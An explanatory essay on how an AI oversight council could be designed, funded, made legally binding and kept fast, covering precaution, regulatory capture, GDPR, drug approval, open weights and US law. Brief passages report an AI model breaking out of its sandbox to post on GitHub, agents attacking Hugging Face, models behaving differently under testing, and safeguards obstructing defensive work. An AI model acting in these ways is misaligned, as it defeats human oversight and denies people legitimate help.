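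Thierer argues that people learn what a technology is good for, and how to cope with its faults, by using it, so a regulator that prevents mistakes also prevents this learning. The loss is easy to overlook. In 2013 the FDA ordered the genetic testing company 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 kit. Customers harmed by a misleading result could have complained, but people who never took the test couldn't know what it would have told them.

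Thierer makes an exception for harms that can't be undone after release. He accepts that governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and he thinks precaution might make sense when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A published model that helps someone start an epidemic meets most of these criteria, while a companion chatbot that leaves people vaguely sad meets few.

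A supporter of a council is most likely to disagree with Thierer's criterion that a harm be "highly probable." A 1 percent chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million people is improbable, but it amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. Thierer's criteria would generally count against precaution in this case. He also wants regulators to weigh costs and benefits case by case, though, which might lead him to accept it. Both sides would need a reliable estimate of the probability, which nobody has.

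Precaution can also be dangerous. Thierer quotes Cass Sunstein's warning that steps to avert a catastrophe make no sense if they create catastrophic risks of their own. Keeping a model like Mythos from hospitals' security staff might create such a risk.

### Why a fixed cost favours large companies

Public choice theory uses economics to study politics, assuming that officials and lobbyists pursue their own interests as other people do. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation and manage to shape it for their own benefit. Part of the reason is that a few companies share the gains while many customers share the costs. Suppose a testing rule keeps out new competitors, which allows five developers to charge 100 million customers an extra $10 a year. Each developer gains $200 million a year and can afford excellent lobbyists, while few customers would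 give up an afternoon to save $10.

Thierer adds that established companies exploit fears about new technology to protect their older products. He quotes Jim Cooper, then a Democratic congressman from Tennessee, who said that "the future has no lobbyists".

A rule can favour large companies even if nobody has captured the regulator. Suppose every developer has to spend $10 million a year on reviews:

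| Developer's annual revenue | Review cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 50 percent |
| $200 million | 5 percent |
| $1 billion | 1 percent |
| $50 billion | 0.02 percent |

The cost would barely affect the largest developer, while the smallest would probably close or sell itself to a rival. A cost of this size is plausible. Yun (2024) cites a survey about Europe's data protection law in which 9 percent of respondents expected to spend more than $10 million on compliance, though these were only forecasts.

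Large companies have also already built much of the internal systems that oversight would require. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Gadinis also says that the European Union's AI Act copied companies' own system almost intact. Rules that follow large companies' existing practice add little to their costs, but a newcomer has to build the same systems from scratch.

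### What a threshold changes

A council could exempt small developers. If it reviewed only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, the company earning $20 million would pay nothing, and no company would pay more than 2 percent of its revenue.

The threshold would create a new problem because crossing it would trigger the full fee. A company with $499 million in revenue that added $2 million in sales would owe $10 million. If it kept 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it would need about $50 million in additional sales to cover the fee, so it might choose to stay below the threshold. A fee proportional to revenue avoids this jump. At 0.02 percent, the developer with $50 billion in revenue would still pay $10 million, and the one with $20 million would pay $4,000.

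A revenue threshold also misses dangerous models from companies that sell very little. A threshold based on capability would catch them, but it would bring back the 50 percent bill for a small company with a powerful model. Thomas's threshold of 10^26 operations uses computing power as a rough substitute for capability, but as training methods improve, the same capability takes less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, well below the threshold.

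It would probably be best for the council to choose which models to review based on their capability, and to charge developers based on their revenue. Larger companies would then pay for the review of a small developer's dangerous model, but the small developer would still lose time. A startup with one product and six months of cash would spend a sixth of its money during a 30-day review.

### What happened to new apps after Europe's privacy law

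The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some evidence of what happens when a rule meant to protect a value, here privacy, applies to a whole market. Since May 2018 it has required app developers to protect users' data and get consent to process it. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019.

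About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter. Around the time the law took effect, 600,000 left in one quarter, and about a third of all apps were gone within three quarters. These apps accounted for only 3.3 percent of usage on average, so most users probably didn't miss them.

The fall in new apps was more worrying. Janßen and colleagues estimate that 47.2 percent fewer apps entered the store after the law, and that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. The extra cost seems to have discouraged future successes almost as much as failures, which suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed. Using an economic model, the researchers estimate that consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, fell by 32 percent in the long run.

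Users got somewhat more privacy in return. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50 percent to about 44 percent, though part of this drop continued an earlier trend. The estimated loss doesn't account for any privacy benefits that users don't notice.

Critics doubt that the law caused most of the departures. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, point out that the study has no control group and overlooks Google's removal of outdated apps, which began at about that time. More than 100,000 apps disappeared on one day in March 2018, nearly two months before the law applied. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps over the quarters that followed the law.

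A control group would have been hard to find, because the law covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based. But Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven reported removing an app because of new requirements and costs, and one in 11 had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. Both declines began before the law took effect. The researchers think developers were preparing for it, but a maturing market could have produced the same pattern.

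The mass departure is a poor guide to an AI council's effects, because the privacy law applied to hobbyists as well as large companies, whereas most council proposals would cover only a few frontier developers. It is more relevant that success is unpredictable. If the cost of review discourages ten potential competitors, nobody can know whether one of them would have built a better or safer model than the existing companies.

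### What drug approval shows about delay

Delay also hurts the people who would have used a product. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in exchange for faster reviews. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the quicker access to drugs was worth 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. Their extreme upper bound for the loss from unsafe drugs was about 56,000 life-years. To get that figure, they attributed every later withdrawal to faster review and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

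The larger figure is an estimate of the economic gain from faster review, converted into life-years, not a count of patients who survived. It therefore depends on the value the researchers gave to a year of life. Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Subtracting the highest cost from the lowest gain still leaves $1.4 billion.

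These studies support speeding up review rather than abolishing it. Companies still had to test their drugs, and the fees helped the agency hire more reviewers. A council with enough staff might therefore save a good deal of time without lowering its standards.

Other research suggests that the right amount of caution depends on the disease. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will appear to work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, compared the harm from approving a bad drug with the harm from rejecting a good one for 25 deadly diseases. They found that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the standard. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, which is stricter than the standard.

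An AI council could apply the same reasoning. Suppose reviewing a model for a month costs the public $2 billion in delayed benefits. If the model could cause a $1 trillion disaster, the review is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of that disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the worst plausible outcome is $1 billion in fraud, the review costs more than it could save. A council that gave every model the same review would be too strict with some and too lenient with others.

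The FDA has clinical trials to help it estimate both kinds of mistake, while an AI council would often have to guess. A drug's side effects mostly harm the patients who take it, but an AI model can harm people who never used it. The FDA can also order a dangerous drug off the market, while some AI models can't be withdrawn.

### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. A council that later discovered a danger could tell the developer to delete its own copy but couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

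A review before release is especially important for open-weight models, but their developers may be the least able to afford one because many give their models away and have little revenue. A revenue threshold would exempt these developers, while a flat fee could put them out of business.

Open models also limit the power of the largest developers. A business that dislikes their prices or rules can run an open model itself, and outside researchers can study how it works. The person Hayek called "the man on the spot" can adapt the model to circumstances its developer knows nothing about. If a council made publishing weights impractical, the public would depend even more on the few companies the council was meant to restrain.

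A council could reduce the conflict by judging how much danger a model adds to what people can already download. If an equally capable foreign model is available, blocking a domestic one protects almost nobody. But the least careful developer in the world would then set the standard for everyone.

A council could also ask the developer to offer the model as an online service for a few months before publishing the weights. People would still learn by using it, as Thierer wants, while the developer can correct mistakes or switch the service off. But attackers might wait for the weights. A model that behaves well online with its safeguards could be dangerous without them, so reviewers should also test it with the safeguards removed.

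### Would delay hand the lead to China?

President Trump opposed new restrictions on AI throughout September 2026. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Gadinis), and later that month he promised never to stifle the technology. His adviser David Sacks complained that requiring approval before release would help China.

The American lead seems short. Kahn reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, much sooner than many had expected. At a conference in Shanghai that month, Xi Jinping presented China as a champion of open-source AI and offered developing countries Chinese technology and training. If American developers stopped publishing models, many of those countries might build on Chinese ones.

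The effect of a delay depends on which activity it holds up. During a 30-day review of a finished model, the developer's engineers can begin work on the next one. Each release then comes a month later than it otherwise would, but the delays don't accumulate from one model to the next.

Delaying the research itself would set a developer back more. Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model to develop its successor could be as short as 60 days. If a new generation normally takes 180 days, even a 60-day wait would extend that to 240. In two years the developer would complete about three generations instead of four, while a Chinese rival that didn't wait would complete four. The argument about China is strong against this kind of delay, unless China accepts the same wait.

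Delaying a release might even slow Chinese developers down if they are copying American models, because they can't copy a model until they can use it. Kahn notes speculation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic or OpenAI model, a technique called distillation. Nobody had proved this by July, when the US government said it would investigate whether Chinese developers were taking American intellectual property.

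Safety failures can also slow an industry. OpenAI had to pause an internal model that spent an hour looking for and finding weaknesses in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in order to post a result on the website GitHub. Boeing developed the 737 MAX airliner under pressure from its rival Airbus. After two crashes killed 346 people, American authorities grounded the plane for about 20 months. An earlier and stricter review might have saved lives and also saved Boeing time. But a company usually decides when to end its own pause, whereas a cautious council could keep a model on hold long after its developer had fixed the problem.

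Excessive caution can also send customers to Chinese models. Hugging Face said it had turned to one when responding to the attack by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on American models hindered its defence, according to an article linked in Kahn's newsletter.

### Concern, advantage or both?

Some people suspect the motives of the largest developers when they ask for oversight. In The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, welcomes Amodei's call to slow down but thinks it could be an effort to pre-empt government regulation. She also says the returns haven't justified the vast cost of training. A shared slowdown, if antitrust law allowed one, could therefore save the leading companies money and keep them in the lead.

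There is also evidence of real concern. Anthropic confined Mythos to a small group of partners in April and, according to Gadinis, widened access only in July. It gave up sales in the meantime, though the decision also advertised how powerful the model was. Hassabis and Amodei would both exempt developers of less capable models, so most startups would avoid the heaviest costs in the table. Those costs would fall on the next company to reach the frontier, the competitor the leaders have most reason to fear.

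People can also support oversight out of both concern and commercial interest. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between groups with these different motives "bootleggers and Baptists", because bootleggers supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for profit and Baptists supported them out of conviction. The same executive can have both motives. Opponents of oversight have interests too. Aidan Gomez, who called the planned Standards Authority a cartel, runs a company that competes with the authority's founders.

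Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to check which companies a rule would burden. Free reviews for small developers would help the leaders' competitors. Limits on how companies use their own unreleased models would mostly burden the leaders, because their unreleased models are the most capable. Amodei's waiting period, which is one such limit, would burden Anthropic more than a company with a weaker model, although Anthropic would keep its position if all its close rivals had to wait too.

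## What could make a council's decisions binding and keep it independent?

A developer will follow a decision it dislikes only if it would lose something by refusing. A council that can impose such a loss gets that power from a contract, a company's charter, government purchasing, a statute or a licensing system, and whoever granted the power can usually take it back.

### Five sources of authority

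A developer can promise by contract to obey a council. Schuett and colleagues explain that the council should then be a separate legal entity, because a company can't easily make an enforceable promise to one of its own committees. They also warn that even a separate council couldn't force the developer to comply, and that the worst legal consequence for the developer would be liability for breaking the contract.

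A council would have trouble proving that a breach cost it anything, so the contract should state in advance how much the developer would owe. If that sum is $100 million and releasing a model on time is worth $500 million, the developer gains $400 million by breaking its promise. Setting the sum at $10 billion wouldn't help, because American courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is far out of proportion to the expected loss. Contracts also expire, and the two sides can rewrite them by agreement. An irrevocable trust like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board protects a council's budget, but it doesn't oblige the developer to keep following the council's decisions.

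A company's charter, the founding document that sets out who holds power in it, can give more protection. It could create a special class of shares that lets the council appoint directors or veto a release. If managers ignored the veto, a court could stop them instead of just making them pay damages. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors and shareholders can amend a charter together, but a class of shares usually gets its own vote on changes that would harm its rights. The people who control the company could still try to avoid the council's control, such as by moving the company's models to a new company with a different charter.

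Governments can also refuse to buy from developers that ignore a council, as Frazier proposes for his council chosen by lot. The president could impose such a condition without waiting for Congress, as Thomas notes, but a later president could drop it just as easily.

A statute can bind developers without their consent. Legislators can repeal it, but they can also weaken a council without publicly voting on whether it should exist, by cutting its budget or leaving its seats empty.

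A licence to operate usually rests on a statute too, but it requires the developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model, just as a British clinic needs permission before it stores embryos. This makes it important to specify what happens if the council doesn't have enough members to vote. That could plausibly happen, since the National Labor Relations Board couldn't decide cases for most of 2025 because President Trump had removed one of its members. If a model may go on sale unless the council objects within 30 days, a president could free every developer from review by leaving seats empty. If every model needs approval before it goes on sale, the empty seats would block all new models, and developers themselves would demand new members.

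### What competitors may agree among themselves

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It hardly affects a developer that sets up its own council, because doing so involves no agreement with competitors. Developers that share a council face a greater antitrust risk.

Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A shared test for whether a model helps people make pathogens would probably be legal under that comparison. A pact to stop training for six months would be much riskier legally, because the companies would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

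Concern for safety isn't in itself a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed structures. The Court answered that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous for an industry. Certification can also lead to lawsuits. In 1961 the Court allowed a maker of gas burners to sue a trade association that had denied it a seal of approval, because the association's members included gas companies that wouldn't supply gas for unapproved burners. An AI developer without a certificate might bring a similar case if the council's members included cloud companies that refused to host its models.

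A state AI council run by developers would need active state supervision to be exempt from antitrust law. The Supreme Court applied this requirement in 2015 to a North Carolina licensing board controlled by dentists, which had driven cheaper teeth-whitening services out of business.

In July 2026 Thomas listed an antitrust exception for safety coordination among the measures Congress would still have to enact. He suggested that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. This would give a shared council some legal protection but make it dependent on the president.

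### How much public power can a private body have?

Congress could solve the antitrust problem by giving a private council authority over the industry. The law would then have to satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, which allows a private body to help the government regulate only if a government agency remains in charge. Courts disagree about how closely the agency must supervise.

The leading dispute is over a private authority that Congress created in 2020 to write and enforce national rules for horse racing, under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2022 that the FTC had too little control over the rules, so Congress let the agency rewrite them. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports that all three appeals courts to consider the amended arrangement have upheld its rulemaking provisions.

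The courts are still divided over enforcement. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits think the FTC's power to change the rules gives it enough control over how the authority investigates and fines people. On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) again disagreed, after reconsidering the case in light of a 2025 Supreme Court decision that allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy programme. In the telephone case, as FBT Gibbons explains, the private company only advised and the government agency decided. The racing authority could search, subpoena and fine people before the FTC had any say. By July, rulings from both sides of the split were heading to the Supreme Court.

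FINRA, the brokerage regulator, has fared better so far. Alpine Securities, a broker that FINRA wanted to expel, challenged the regulator's constitutionality in 2022. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled only that FINRA couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC, which supervises FINRA, had reviewed the decision. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined in June 2025 to hear the case. Judge Beryl Howell then dismissed Alpine's whole complaint in April 2026, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. She found that FINRA is a private body and is subordinate to the SEC "at every turn".

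Howell said she lacked jurisdiction over one claim, that firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury. That claim may be the most serious remaining threat to the model. In June the Sixth Circuit ruled against a firm owner who said FINRA had no power over him, but the judges raised doubts about deciding such cases without a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). In October another broker asked the Supreme Court to review FINRA's power to impose fines in-house (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

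An AI council would be safest legally if it could only recommend penalties and a government agency had the power to impose them. The agency would need enough technical staff to judge the recommendations for itself. The planned Standards Authority would avoid the nondelegation problem because it would exercise no public power.

### The president can now dismiss most commissioners

Until 2026, Congress could protect the members of many federal commissions by letting the president dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three. It held that officials who use executive power must answer to the president, who may therefore dismiss them at will. It also overruled the 1935 precedent on which most independent commissions relied.

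The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of other commissions at will. The Supreme Court didn't fully define executive power, but it included issuing rules for private parties, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court. A federal council that could block an AI model would almost certainly exercise such power, as would the commission Cass Sunstein has proposed. A purely advisory council would do none of these things, so its members might still have some protection from removal.

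The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI council would lack. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) also describes the Federal Reserve ruling as a narrow one about a governor who hadn't been given a chance to argue her case.

Congress could still stop a president from pushing decisions through a council by requiring a supermajority, or a minimum number of members present, for any decision. Suppose a council has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act. The president's appointees couldn't approve a favoured company's model alone. But the president could still paralyse the council by dismissing the other two, because the remaining three couldn't reach four votes.

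To get around the ruling, Thomas would give the important decisions to a private nonprofit's board, which the president can't dismiss, and let only the board remove its own members. But this could weaken another part of his legal case, because the more the board is protected from the government, the harder it is to argue that the government is in charge. When the Fifth Circuit explained why FINRA has a better claim to legality than the racing authority, it mentioned that the SEC can remove FINRA's directors.

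The libertarian Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* raises a further objection. It argues that directors who issue binding federal rules are federal officers, even if they work for a private corporation, and so must be appointed in the way the Constitution requires. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in the racing case. If the Supreme Court accepted it, the president would probably also gain the power to dismiss the directors.

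An American council with binding legal power can't be completely independent of the president, because he can dismiss either its members or the officials who supervise them. A council based on a contract or charter avoids this problem, but its authority then depends on the developer.

### Rules about what a model may say

The First Amendment stops the government from restricting speech because it dislikes the content, except in narrow circumstances. The Supreme Court hasn't directly decided whether a model's answers count as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority treated the way a social media company selects and arranges posts as expression, and said a state couldn't interfere with those choices to impose its own idea of balance. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the same protection applies when an AI system makes the choices. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida,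 hearing a mother's lawsuit over her son's death, said she wasn't yet prepared to treat a companion chatbot's output as speech. The companies later settled, so no appeals court ruled in the case.

Even if answers aren't the model's own speech, a developer that writes a constitution for its model has chosen what to express, and users have some right to receive information. A council created by statute would probably lose in court if it ordered models to discourage divorce. A ban on detailed help with biological weapons would be more likely to survive because the government's interest is so strong. Tests of what a model can do, protection for whistleblowers and security requirements would be safer still, since they don't depend on the opinions a model expresses.

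A restriction can be unlawful even if it is called advice. Rhode Island's Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth sent distributors lists of objectionable books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. It had no power to ban books, but distributors withdrew them. The Supreme Court held in 1963 that this was unconstitutional censorship. Courts could reach the same conclusion about an AI council that backed its advice to developers with the threat of prosecution.

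The government can generally set conditions on the values of the models it buys, but it has less freedom to require a developer to give the same values to models sold to others. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that required health charities to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for federal money to fight HIV, partly because the rule governed what they said outside the funded programme.

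The First Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't stop a developer from letting a council set up by contract decide how its model discusses divorce. This form of council therefore has the most freedom to deal with values, although it has the least power over the company.

### What Europe, California and Illinois have already created

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving outsiders a formal role, through an advisory forum. The European Commission appoints its members from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia, balancing commercial and non-commercial interests. Five organisations have permanent seats, including the EU's human rights agency and its cybersecurity agency. The forum advises the Commission and national governments, and publishes a yearly report on its work. A philosopher could get one of the academic seats, and a consumer group could represent the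 public, but the Act reserves no seats for ordinary citizens and gives the forum no power over developers.

The Commission also selects the experts on the Act's scientific panel, who must be independent of AI developers and can't take instructions from anyone. The panel can send the Commission a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Most advisory bodies lack such a direct route to an authority that can act. But the panel has no lay seats, and the people best placed to say which risks the public would accept sit on the forum instead.

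California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. Independent verification organisations that meet the law's requirements for expertise will assess AI models. Developers can choose not to take part if they don't think a good assessment is worth having.

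An earlier version of SB 813 proposed something closer to a council. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a commission with seats for a large AI business, a small one, an academic expert on AI safety and a representative of civil society, all appointed by the governor. The final title in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) mentions only the verification organisations, so legislators appear to have dropped the commission and, with it, the representation of other groups.

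The second bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A 2025 version defined an auditor as any person or firm that assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party. Registration makes it easier to identify unqualified auditors, but it doesn't stop a developer from hiring the most lenient registered auditor. Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect by providing for annual audits. Neither the registry nor the audits give the public a seat on a council.

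### Design choices that protect independence

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making process, and resources. They don't recommend one design for every company, but their discussion shows how a detail can undermine a council that otherwise seems strong. For example, if too many members must be present for a vote, the council will tend to do nothing. If it can meet only when the company asks, it can't respond to an emergency. If the company's directors can override a decision with the same majority the council needed to make it, the decision is binding only when the directors agree.

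An external board is more independent than an internal committee but usually knows less about how the company works. It could send a member to sit in on safety meetings, though that member, like an embedded evaluator, might grow too close to the team.

A council's independence depends most on its access to information, its right to publish, its funding, and how its members are appointed and removed. Access to information probably matters most, because members can't object to a plan they have never heard of. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can withhold documents, delay them or bury the important page in a long file. They recommend checking several sources against each other, including internal auditors and trusted employees. The council could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, but only if the company promised not to punish employees for using it and the council could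 act if the company broke that promise.

The right to publish means little if the developer can veto what the council says. Because a developer is tempted to call an embarrassing finding dangerous, the council should decide what to withhold for security, and an outside judge or security official should settle disputes.

Funding matters most over the long term. Schuett and colleagues put the annual budget of Meta's Oversight Board at $20 million, so the company's original $130 million would last six and a half years. To spend $20 million a year indefinitely, a council would need an endowment of about $500 million, assuming it could safely withdraw 4 percent a year. That would be a modest sum for a leading AI developer, and it would free the council from having to ask for more. A levy like the one Thomas proposes could do the same without an endowment.

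The same people shouldn't control both appointment and removal. Schuett and colleagues suggest having a special committee choose the first members, who would then choose their own successors. This keeps the company out of appointments, but members may keep choosing people like themselves. For a council meant to represent the public, filling some seats by lottery would be better. Removal should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as taking a developer's money. Members should never be removed for how they voted on a case. A single long term would also be better than a renewable one.

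### A 90-day decision and a seven-week lead

A well-designed council could still be too slow. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a leading model typically stayed in the lead for roughly seven weeks between 2024 and mid-2026. Suppose a council needs 90 days to hear evidence, consult the public and write its reasons. If it starts when a new leading model is ready, a rival will typically have a better one about six weeks before the council finishes.

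The council would also fall behind. With a new model taking first place every seven weeks, it would receive about seven a year, but it could decide only four if it handled one case at a time. After two years it would have a backlog of roughly seven, not counting any frontier model that never reached first place. Two panels working in parallel could just about keep up.

A council's decision can still be useful after a rival has overtaken the model, because a model in second place may have far more users than the leader and can still help someone build a weapon. But if only the leading developer had to wait 90 days, it would lose its lead, so it would have a strong reason to avoid the council. If all developers had to wait, their ranking would stay the same and the public would get each model 90 days later.

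Review before release could cause less delay if it started during training. The council could spend the first 60 days examining the developer's plans and safeguards while training continued, and the last 30 on the finished model, so only those 30 days would delay the release. But a model may turn out more capable than its developer expected, and the council would then have spent two-thirds of its time on the wrong safeguards.

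A slow council would use its time better by setting standing rules than by reviewing each model. The members could take 90 days to decide how much help with a pathogen is too much for a model to give, which tests should measure it, and what safeguards a model needs above that level. Staff would then apply the rule to each new model in a week or two. If the rule lasted a year, one deliberation would cover about seven leading models instead of one. Standing rules also suit lay members, who could debate the acceptable risk without interpreting new test results every month. But a rule covers only dangers that somebody anticipated. Models that learned to behave differently during tests, for instance, could pass for months before the council changed the rule.

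The council needs emergency powers for such surprises. Three members, including one lay member, could pause a release for 14 days if staff found a serious danger that no rule covered. The pause would end unless the full council confirmed it. Ordinary procedures would be too slow. The Oversight Board's bylaws, as Schuett and colleagues quote them, require at least eight weeks' notice for a meeting in person, which is longer than a leading model typically stays at the top. The bylaws require only two days' notice for a remote meeting, and less in an emergency.

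Emergency powers are also the easiest to abuse. An official who wanted to hurt a company could ask for one pause after another, so the law should forbid a second pause on the same evidence. American speech law may also require limits on pauses. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films because the censors could take too long. It said they had to either approve a film within a short, fixed period or go to court to ban it. If model output counts as speech, a council's power to delay a model for 90 days and leave the developer to appeal would be open to the same challenge.

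The best arrangement is probably a small set of standing rules, quick tests by staff and a short emergency pause. The council would save its full 90-day review for models that fail a test or present an issue the rules don't cover. Its members would then decide fewer cases about individual products but have time to understand each one.

### Who would oversee the council?

A council with the power to stop a model could be lazy, corrupt or wrong. Schuett and colleagues suggest a central "meta oversight board" to oversee the boards of several companies, and leave the idea for further research. Such a board would help to compare councils and spot one that had become too friendly with its developer. But somebody would have to oversee that board too, and a government or an industry that wanted to control every council could start by taking control of that one board.

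Different institutions could check different parts of the council's work. Courts could decide whether the council had stayed within its remit and heard the developer fairly. Public auditors could examine its spending and its members' financial interests. A legislature could review its record every few years and decide whether to renew it. None of them should be able to reverse a decision merely because they would have judged the risk differently, since they would then have the final say on risk instead of the council.

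Appeals would have to be quick to be useful. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), which gives one side of a pending case, describes a North Carolina broker whom FINRA penalised by more than $70,000. FINRA took four years to investigate and punish him, the SEC took four more to decide his appeal, and further proceedings lasted another two before any court heard him. That delay would be about 70 times as long as an AI developer's lead. A law creating a council could give a court two weeks to rule on an emergency pause and let the release go ahead if the court missed the deadline, except where the danger was a mass-casualty weapon.
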